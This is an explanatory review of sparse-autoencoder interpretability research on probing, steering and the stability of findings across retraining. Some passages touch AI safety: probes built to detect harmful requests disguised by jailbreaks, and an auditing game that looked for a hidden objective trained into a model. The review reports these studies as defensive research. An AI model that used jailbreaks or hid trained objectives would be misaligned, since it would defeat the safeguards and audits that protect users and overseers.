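In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether probes could detect harmful user requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying) disguised them. They expected SAE probes to do no better on familiar examples than dense probes, the ordinary kind that use the whole activation, but to generalize better to new ones.

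The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and rewrote others to make them harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 examples and used different sources, jailbreaks and rewrites.

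The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. SAE probes with a single latent could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents could fit the training data and do well on similar examples, but it did noticeably worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

A dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could hardly have beaten it. Neel Nanda, who led the team, said a close second would have been acceptable. But the gap between the two worried the team because it suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

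The researchers also checked whether poor SAE training explained the gap. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, without any replies from the model. Training new SAEs on real chat data helped about as much as fine-tuning the existing ones, and resetting some latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

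Part of the remaining gap came from information the SAEs had lost. On familiar test data, a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. Out of distribution, its AUC was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. SAE reconstructions can therefore seem adequate on familiar data but lack information a classifier needs on unfamiliar data.

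SAEs still contributed to the dense probe's success by helping to clean its training data. In an early version of the data, only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two classes was a question-mark detector. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The researchers suspect that they could have found the faults by other means, given more time.

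The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority because of its own results, similar failures elsewhere, and known defects such as absorption. It suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but expected them to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models.

### What a failed probe implies

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Marks said that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce probes that generalize better. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can find it and SAEs can't.

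A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model may have its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, that mostly coincides with the human concept of harmful intent. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would still make mistakes on human labels, while a dense probe could learn the human concept from those labels. The commenter proposed that a fairer test for SAEs would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

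If that explanation is right, the DeepMind result weakens the usefulness claim for SAEs but not the content claim. The SAE could represent the model accurately and still be poor at detecting the concepts people care about. But the result is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the SAE learned its concepts badly. The lost reconstruction accuracy shows that at least some of the problem was in the SAE.

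The choice of layer may also have hurt the SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran all their Gemma 2 9B comparisons at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. If a model represents a concept with one direction at layer 12 but spreads it over many by layer 20, a dense probe can still combine those directions, while a probe on 16 SAE latents may not be able to. Choosing the layer separately for each method, using validation data, would test this.

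### Newer SAEs and scarcer data

There is only weak evidence that the original SAE designs were too crude. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types on Gemma 2 2B, from the first ReLU SAEs to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer types did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the differences between datasets were much larger.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer design. This design outperformed existing SAEs on SAEBench's standard sparse probing test at both layers and both sparsity levels tested. The improvement was marginal on the 113 datasets, so using SAEBench alone would have made the design look like a clear advance for detection.

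Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the case where a developer has thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a few of misbehaviour. They trained probes to detect spam. Each training set had 1 to 10 spam emails and either 1,750 normal emails or only as many normal emails as spam ones. For the five best types of probe, the additional normal emails raised AUC by 0.045 on average.

The choice of SAE also mattered. On Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408. This fits the earlier finding that higher L0 helps probing, although the two SAEs also differed in size. When Tyagi and Heimersheim added spam written by a language model, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 to 20 times as many synthetic examples as real ones, while the gains for linear probes tapered off. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and they caution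 that rare, complex misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

All these tests start with a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains most of the negative results, including those of AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs also did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts. They think SAEs are better suited to problems where the concept is unknown and has to be found, such as working out what makes people click on a headline.

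Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, developed by Movva and colleagues. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of whole texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods that count phrases or group texts by topic, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

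A latent can also be useful for discovery despite errors that would make it a poor detector. If a latent for protests misses a third of the relevant headlines, a monitor built on it misses them too. But once the latent leads a researcher to suspect that protests matter, the researcher can have a language model label every headline for that topic and test the hypothesis without the latent. Absorption and poor generalization across languages therefore matter less for discovery, unless they hide a concept completely.

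The case for using SAEs for discovery is based on fewer comparisons, some by the methods' developers, than the case against using them for detection. Strong baselines have narrowed the SAE advantage in discovery too. Marks helped run an auditing game in which investigators looked for a hidden objective trained into a language model. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but Marks reported that semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. However, semantic search needs access to the training data, which an outside investigator may not have.

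Marks thinks SAEs are most promising when people know which concept they want to control but have no labelled data that isolate it. In one such experiment, researchers used SAE latents to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. They had no gender labels and chose the latents by reading the text that activated them. Another team later got good results by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thinks the SAE approach could work where there is no comparable list of words to delete.

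## Changing model behaviour: sparse autoencoders against prompting

Researchers also use SAE latents to change what a language model writes, a technique called steering. Moving an activation along a latent's decoder vector may make the model write about whatever the latent represents. To judge whether steering is useful, researchers compare it with other ways of getting the same result, including asking for it in the prompt.

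### How to steer with a latent

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value α. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It encodes the activation x and decodes the latent values to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. It records the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. It replaces the value of latent i with α and leaves the other latents alone.
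4. It decodes the edited values.
5. It adds e back and passes the result to the next layer.

Without the last step, the model would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. With it, everything cancels except the change to the one latent:

$$x_{steered} = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

When the tilted SAE from the worked example encodes the activation (3, 5), only latent 3 fires, with a value of 5.8, so the reconstruction is (3.48, 4.64) and the error is (−0.48, 0.36). Clamping latent 1 to 4 changes the decoded vector to (7.48, 4.64). Adding the error gives (7, 5), which is the original activation plus 4(1, 0).

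Many researchers skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of d_i to every activation. Addition changes the activation at every token by the same amount, while clamping changes it less where the latent is already active. With either method, steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly produces repetitive nonsense.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer it used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses. These responses were the training data for the methods that learn from examples.

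The two tasks are concept detection and steering. In detection, a method must identify which of about 72 new passages contain the concept. Some passages use a related word in a different sense. In steering, Gemma answers ten general instructions while the method pushes it to include the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose one of 14 steering strengths and the other five to measure the result.

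GPT-4o-mini then gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own run of the benchmark. When they clamped a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its total, the harmonic mean, was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. When they clamped a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, Gemma described the sights of Beijing. It scored 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0, because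 1/I grows without limit as the instruction score I approaches zero. A method therefore can't make up for a 0 on the instruction with a higher concept score.

These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | For steering, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept; for detection, it rates the passage | 0.929 | 0.894 |
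| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | Retrains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation on negative examples from that on positive ones | 0.942 | 0.239 |
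| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | Uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses a classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19 in every setting. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the SAE 94.5% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Difference in means, which requires only two averages and a subtraction, beat the SAE 58.7% of the time.

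The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A probe's direction only has to separate two sets of examples, which it can do without much effect on what the model writes. In the two SAE rows, choosing latents with labelled data raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Much of the SAE's failure at detection therefore came from the descriptions on Neuronpedia, but a latent that detects a concept well may still steer poorly.

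Wu and colleagues used addition to apply the latents for the scores above. When they clamped the latents instead, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Descriptions usually say which text makes a latent fire, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model write. For each latent, they applied the model's final step, which turns activations into token predictions, directly to the decoder vector, and kept the 20 tokens it favoured most. They then gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", forced the latent to a high value, and found which of the 20 tokens the model now ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

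$$\text{output score} \approx \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The score also subtracts the same quantity measured without the intervention, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. Because V is so large, the score is nearly equal to p for any highly ranked token.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma fires on the word "primary" but has an output score, which measures its effect on the model's output, of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22, whose top-listed word is "hair", has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents scored high both for matching their input and for affecting the output. Those that matched their input were common in the first half of the model's layers, and those that affected the output were common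 in the last third.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model and kept only latents above a minimum output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
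| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered results with Wu and colleagues' figures. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total increase over Wu and colleagues' score came before filtering.

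Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled different instructions or that the language model judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the three scores in a different order. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the scores for each response and then averaged the results, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each score over the test responses and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one response scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so the first method gives 0. Averaging the scores first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower result, so the SAE scores in the table are probably somewhat inflated compared with the baselines, which Arad and colleagues copied from AxBench.

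Filtering also removes concepts, so the filtered SAE's average covers only those whose latents passed, while the baselines' averages cover all 500 concepts at a layer. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts. In an earlier test across all layers, even the 0.01 threshold removed about 60% of latents.

### Relabelling latents with tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent and tag, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent fired, predicted the tag if that share passed a threshold, and compared the predictions with the real tags.

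Their score is a version of F1 that corrects for how common a tag is and heavily penalizes false alarms. With their settings, a latent that fires on half the tagged posts and on 0.1% of the others scores 0.40. If it fires on 1% of the others instead, it scores 0.09. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best-matched pairs. They clamped each latent at 20 strengths, chose the best strength for each one, and tested it on instructions they had not used to choose it.

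Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering on layers 17 and 32 of the 9B chat model and present the results as plots. With labels from several of the forums, steering was about as good as LoRA had been in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. Steering did worse than prompting overall but nearly matched it on the concept score alone, so most of the gap comes from fluency and relevance to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of public SAEs.

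Several of their checks help show where the improvement came from:

- **Steering setup.** They also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, using their own procedure. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, so clamping and the more careful strength search don't explain the gain.
- **Strength tuning.** They say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept, so this is not a real difference between the studies.
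- **Choice of latents.** The latents they selected steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. Part of the gain therefore comes from which latents they chose, whatever the labels.
- **Output score.** Removing this filter lowered performance only modestly.
- **Sparsity.** SAEs with low and high L0 steered about equally well.

The new pipeline uses supervision, as AxBench's better baselines did. In AxBench, LoRA trained on 72 positive examples per concept. The new pipeline had at least 50 posts for each Stack Exchange tag and used the rest of the forum as negative examples. But labelled data can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also gave SAEs the labelled examples and steering did not improve.

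The more important advantage is probably the freedom to choose concepts. In AxBench, every method had to handle the same 500 concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 latents and many tags for the best matches, then compared the results with LoRA's scores on AxBench's concepts. Prompting also improved on the new tags, possibly because short labels are easier for Gemma to follow. LoRA might have improved too, but they did not train it or difference in means on the tags they selected. Their results show that an SAE has some latents that steer about as well as LoRA does on average, but not that it will have a good latent for a concept someone needs.

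### When the judge misses the concept

Jørgensen and Hansen also found responses that seemed to match the concept but received a concept score of 0. When steered with a latent for cavalry, Gemma explained that "The horse is ready to eat" means the animal is hungry. With a latent for Spain, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. With a latent for training, it filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", meaning muscle growth.

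Correcting these scores would not always change the total. The responses about Spain and training would still have a harmonic mean of 0, because the first also scored 0 for the instruction and the second scored 0 for fluency. The response about cavalry scored 1 on both other measures, so a concept score of 1 would have raised its total from 0 to 1. A more lenient judge would also raise the scores of competing methods. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some measures, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured particular methods.

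### Whether a good label predicts a causal effect

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five types at six sparsity levels on three language models. They compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its score on AxBench's steering test. The two scores ranked about 65% of SAE pairs in the same order and about 35% in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's τ (the difference between those shares) of 0.30. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and absent or slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more.

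Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed when each latent was forced on. This raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B. Selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.255 and 0.292. However, Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best, which tends to inflate the result.

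The abstract also says that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection (τ of about 0). But the second analysis measures how much each SAE gained from selection, as a percentage of its original score, and an SAE that started low can gain a large percentage and still steer poorly. The finding supports only the weaker claim that interpretability does not predict how much selection helps.

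Wang and colleagues averaged over whole SAEs, so their result is little help in judging whether to trust a particular latent's label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined individual latents at several steering strengths. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B fires on passages where the model says it has no personal thoughts or emotions, so a natural label is "AI disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the latent should have kept that share high, but the share fell to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. At the moderate strength, the model often wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice.

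Much of that philosophical text was repetitive. A standard check for garbled output flagged none of it, but only 12 of the 96 answers had varied wording and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 without steering. The example from Gemma 2 2B is cleaner because the text stayed fluent. Suppressing a latent with a similar label cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as expected from the label. It also raised the share of answers using "we" from 5.6% to 100%, an effect that could not be predicted from the label.

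These cases are striking, but we don't know how common they are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 latents most associated with this kind of text in Qwen and found no other clean example. They say this is partly because Qwen's text breaks down at the strengths where its style changes.

They also found effects that steering one latent at a time would miss. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents left recipes and car instructions intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced text with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of content. One example was a recipe for "TOMOATO SOUP". This happened in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount, and none of 360 for five other sets of three latents.

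*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents and finds that steering success does not steadily improve as more of the top-ranked latents are used. Some highly ranked latents have little effect or work against the goal.

The side effects of steering with an SAE latent are partly predictable beforehand. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured 300 latents in each of four models. Properties of a latent, such as how crowded its decoder vector is, helped predict whether its effect was consistent across texts and how much it disturbed other latents. The most useful property differed between models. When an SAE with 128,000 latents replaced one with 32,000 on the same Llama layer, the predictions remained informative, but using them to choose latents helped less reliably.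 A rule for picking good steering latents may therefore need retesting on each new SAE.

### Is prompting a fair comparison?

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions but not to respond to steering with SAE latents. The objection is partly valid for content claims, since a latent can correspond to something the model uses and still control the output less well than a plain-language request.

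The objection is much weaker against claims about usefulness. People who want to change a chat model's behaviour can use its training to follow instructions, so they have no reason to handicap prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting matters most for practical applications. The objection also doesn't explain why SAEs did worse than difference in means and ReFT-r1, which change activations and don't rely on instructions. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting 0.698, so editing activations can come close to prompting on a smaller model.

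SAE steering can beat prompting in some settings. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models to ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as what caused it or what the alternatives are. The method combines up to 100 latents, using 10,000 to 16,000 example texts per type. For five of the seven types, it made Gemma 2 9B ask the intended type of question more often than a written instruction did. However, Morise reports the best result for each type over a range of steering strengths, and an instruction has no strength to tune. The task is also much narrower than AxBench's.

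Prompting may also be a poor choice when users try to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a reason to want alternatives, but their test uses ordinary requests, so it does not measure whether steering resists jailbreaks better than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen see more promise for steering in research, where it can test whether a latent's label describes something the latent causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results suggest running that test at several steering strengths, because a label that holds at one strength may fail at another.

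## Whether findings built on sparse autoencoders survive retraining

Researchers also use SAEs to reach broader conclusions, such as which latents cause a behaviour, whether one model is simpler than another, or what fine-tuning added. Such a conclusion could survive retraining even if most individual latents change, so researchers have to test it separately.

### Removing a latent and its counterpart

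The simplest causal experiment with an SAE is to remove one latent's contribution from the activations and see how the network's output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether the result depends on the training run. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on a vision model. Li then removed a latent, separately removed its one-to-one match in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

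| Network and layer | Dictionary size | L0 | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder vectors. The pass rate was lowest for SAEs that were barely sparse, using 552 latents per 768-dimensional activation. Lim and colleagues had also found almost no stable latents when k was half the activation's dimension.

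A cosine similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for calling two latents the same, is too low for this purpose. Let c be the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors, ρ the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their activation sizes. At the layer where the latents act, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

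Even if the two latents fire in exactly the same pattern (ρ = 1), a c of 0.7 leaves a difference of at least 0.51. Passing requires a difference of at most 0.25, and therefore a c of at least 0.87. This calculation ignores the later layers, but comparing contributions at the edited layer correctly predicted about 99% of the outcomes at the output.

Li also tried replacing the removed latent with a weighted mixture of all the latents in the other SAE. This raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 1,057 to 1,104 of 2,560 on SigLIP. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so more varied data might improve these figures.

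### Attribution graphs and the margin

An attribution graph shows how latents influence one another on a particular prompt. Its nodes include the active latents at each layer and token, and the weight of an edge is the rate at which a later latent's value changes with an earlier one's. If an edge has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier latent has a value of 2, zeroing the earlier latent should lower the later one by 1. Many graphs use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders miss, so the graph can reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing the error nodes from circuits built from SAE latents severely disrupts the model, so these circuits depend on computation that the latents don't explain.

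Edge weights in an attribution graph do not account for latents switching on or off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) defines a latent's margin as how far its encoder value must move before the SAE changes whether it keeps that latent. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 2 has three latents with encoder values of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9, so the third is 0.1 below the cutoff. If zeroing a latent in the previous layer raises the third value by 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the third latent's activation jumps from 0 to 4.2 and the second's falls from 4.0 to 0. The usual attribution graph covers only latents that were already active, so it predicts no change.

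On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. When the set changed, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Li's margin graph corrects for these switches by adding the predicted change to every encoder value and applying TopK again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. A ReLU SAE has no such jumps, and the usual graph's error on one was only 0.08.

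On a subject–verb agreement task, the margin graph predicted the latents better than the usual graph but predicted the model's output worse. Li put each graph's predicted latent values back into the model and compared the resulting change in output with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the usual graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps much further than the model's activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Much of the switching between latents therefore comes from the SAE's cutoff.

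To test retraining, Li trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents and k = 32. Six runs differed in both starting weights and the shuffling of the data. The other two shared their starting weights and differed only in shuffling. Li then tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's. The weights in a graph are

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where D holds the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, E holds the later SAE's encoder vectors, and J describes how the language model turns small changes at one layer into changes at the next. Retraining the SAEs changes E and D but not J. If each latent in run A is a combination of latents in run B, the same combinations convert B's graph into A's. Li scored the conversion so that 1 is exact and 0 is no better than an empty graph:

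| Part of run A's graph | What Li reconstructed it from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | One-to-one matches in run B | 0.22 |
| All latents | Combinations of run B's latents | 0.57 |
| Active latents only | Combinations of run B's latents, active or not | 0.85 |
| Active latents only | Combinations of run B's active latents | 0.47 |

Attribution graphs normally include only active latents, so the last row comes closest to comparing two published graphs. Less than half of one graph could be recovered from the other. Restricting run B to its active latents lowered the score by 0.38, or by 0.34 when the runs differed only in shuffling. Most of this drop came from leaving out latents just below the cutoff for being active. Adding back the 10% of run B's inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Researchers could therefore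 make graphs from different runs easier to compare by also recording the latents that narrowly missed the cutoff.

The overall error rates hardly changed across the eight runs. The median error after zeroing a latent was between 0.838 and 0.848 for the usual graph and between 0.047 and 0.052 for the margin graph. The experiment covered one small model and one pair of neighbouring layers, and it did not test whether people would explain the model differently after reading two such graphs.

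*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and found that the most predictive latents appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts 6 to 21 times as often as random latents. This stability across prompts does not establish stability across retraining, because a retrained dictionary might divide the same information among different latents.

### Localized effects in physics networks

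*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by being penalized for violating it. These networks take a position and a time and return a value such as temperature. For each of six problems, the researchers trained three networks with different seeds, then three SAEs with different seeds on each network. Each SAE had 512 latents and took activations with 128 entries as input.

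The SAEs' dictionaries matched poorly. The mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching was 0.353, and only 1.5% of latents had a match above 0.7. In 128 dimensions, the nearest of 512 random directions to a given direction would have a similarity of about 0.26, so the agreement was not far above chance.

Patil and colleagues then removed the latents that correlated best with physical quantities, such as the height of a moving wave. They measured the smallest share of positions and times that contained 80% of the resulting change in the output. This share averaged 32% for SAE latents and 59% for principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They concluded that the localization is a property of the network itself, because it was stable even though the latents were not.

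However, these two stability results cover different kinds of randomness. The SAEs that matched poorly were trained with different seeds on the same network. The localization was stable across physics networks trained with different seeds, and the published procedure tests this using only the first of each network's three SAEs. The dictionary did change along with the network, but the paper does not report whether the second and third SAEs gave the same localization on the same network. The paper also reports a spread below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the table it cites gives standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33, perhaps because these include differences between physical quantities.

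There is also a simpler reason to expect localized effects. The SAEs read the last hidden layer, which the network turns into its output with a linear function. Removing latent i therefore changes the output u at position x and time t by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = f_i(x,t)\,(W_{out}\,d_i)$$

The factor in brackets is the same everywhere, so the decoder vector affects only the size of the change and, where the output has two parts, how the change is split between them. The localization score measures how narrowly the latent fires, and the L1 penalty encourages narrow firing in every run. Random latents with similar average activations were about as localized as the chosen ones, with an average difference of 0.03. The result would probably hold if the SAE were retrained with a new seed, but this would be weak evidence that the SAE had found the network's physical concepts.

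### Adversarial training and circuit size

A circuit is a subset of a model's connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests whether a model that is easier for an SAE to describe also has smaller circuits. Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 Small on another billion tokens. A standard copy received ordinary training, while robust copies also learned to predict text from input vectors that an attack had altered to raise the loss. All the copies still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

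The SAE results held across three SAE seeds. The SAEs reconstructed the main robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. At the relevant words, between 1,162 and 1,196 latents were active in the robust model, compared with 1,556 to 1,634 in the standard model. That is about 26% fewer, a much larger gap than the differences between seeds.

One other SAE result was less consistent across seeds. Elimadi zeroed each of the 100 most important latents and measured the average shift in the model's predictions. With the three seeds, the averages were 0.0054, 0.0085 and 0.0109 for the standard model and 0.0064, 0.0062 and 0.0072 for the robust model. The robust model's average was larger with one seed but smaller with the other two. The medians were nearly the same for both models, so a few latents with large effects drove the averages.

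Elimadi measured circuit size without an SAE, by keeping the most important of the model's 32,491 connections and feeding the rest values from a prompt with the names swapped. The table gives the number of connections at which each model first recovered a given share of its full performance:

| Performance recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
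| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi concludes that simpler representations do not always mean smaller circuits, because the robust model had an advantage only at 90% recovery and above. The size of that advantage also depends on how circuit size is measured. The robust model recovered 97% with 2,000 connections, 92% with 4,000, and 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as connections were added, the robust model would need 8,000 and the standard one 16,000, so the gap would be twofold instead of eightfold.

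The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and again with a different training text. But Elimadi compared all four with a single standard model and did not retrain it with another seed. Each circuit also comes from a single run on the same 200 prompts. The three SAE seeds therefore support the claim about simpler representations but do not test the claim about circuit size.

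### Concepts that fine-tuning seems to add

Changing the sparsity method can also overturn a finding. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) re-examined earlier crosscoder work by Lindsey and colleagues. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, here a base model and its chat version. Each latent has one activation value but two decoder vectors, one per model. If the base model's vector shrinks to zero, the latent seems to represent a concept that chat training introduced.

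The L1 penalty can produce such latents by itself. Suppose a concept has a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and λ = 1. The shrinkage formula reduces the base model's share to zero because 0.4 is below λ/2, so the concept seems to exist only in the chat model. The penalty is also the same whether the two models share one latent for a concept or each has its own. BatchTopK avoids this second problem because two latents use twice as much of the sparsity limit as one.

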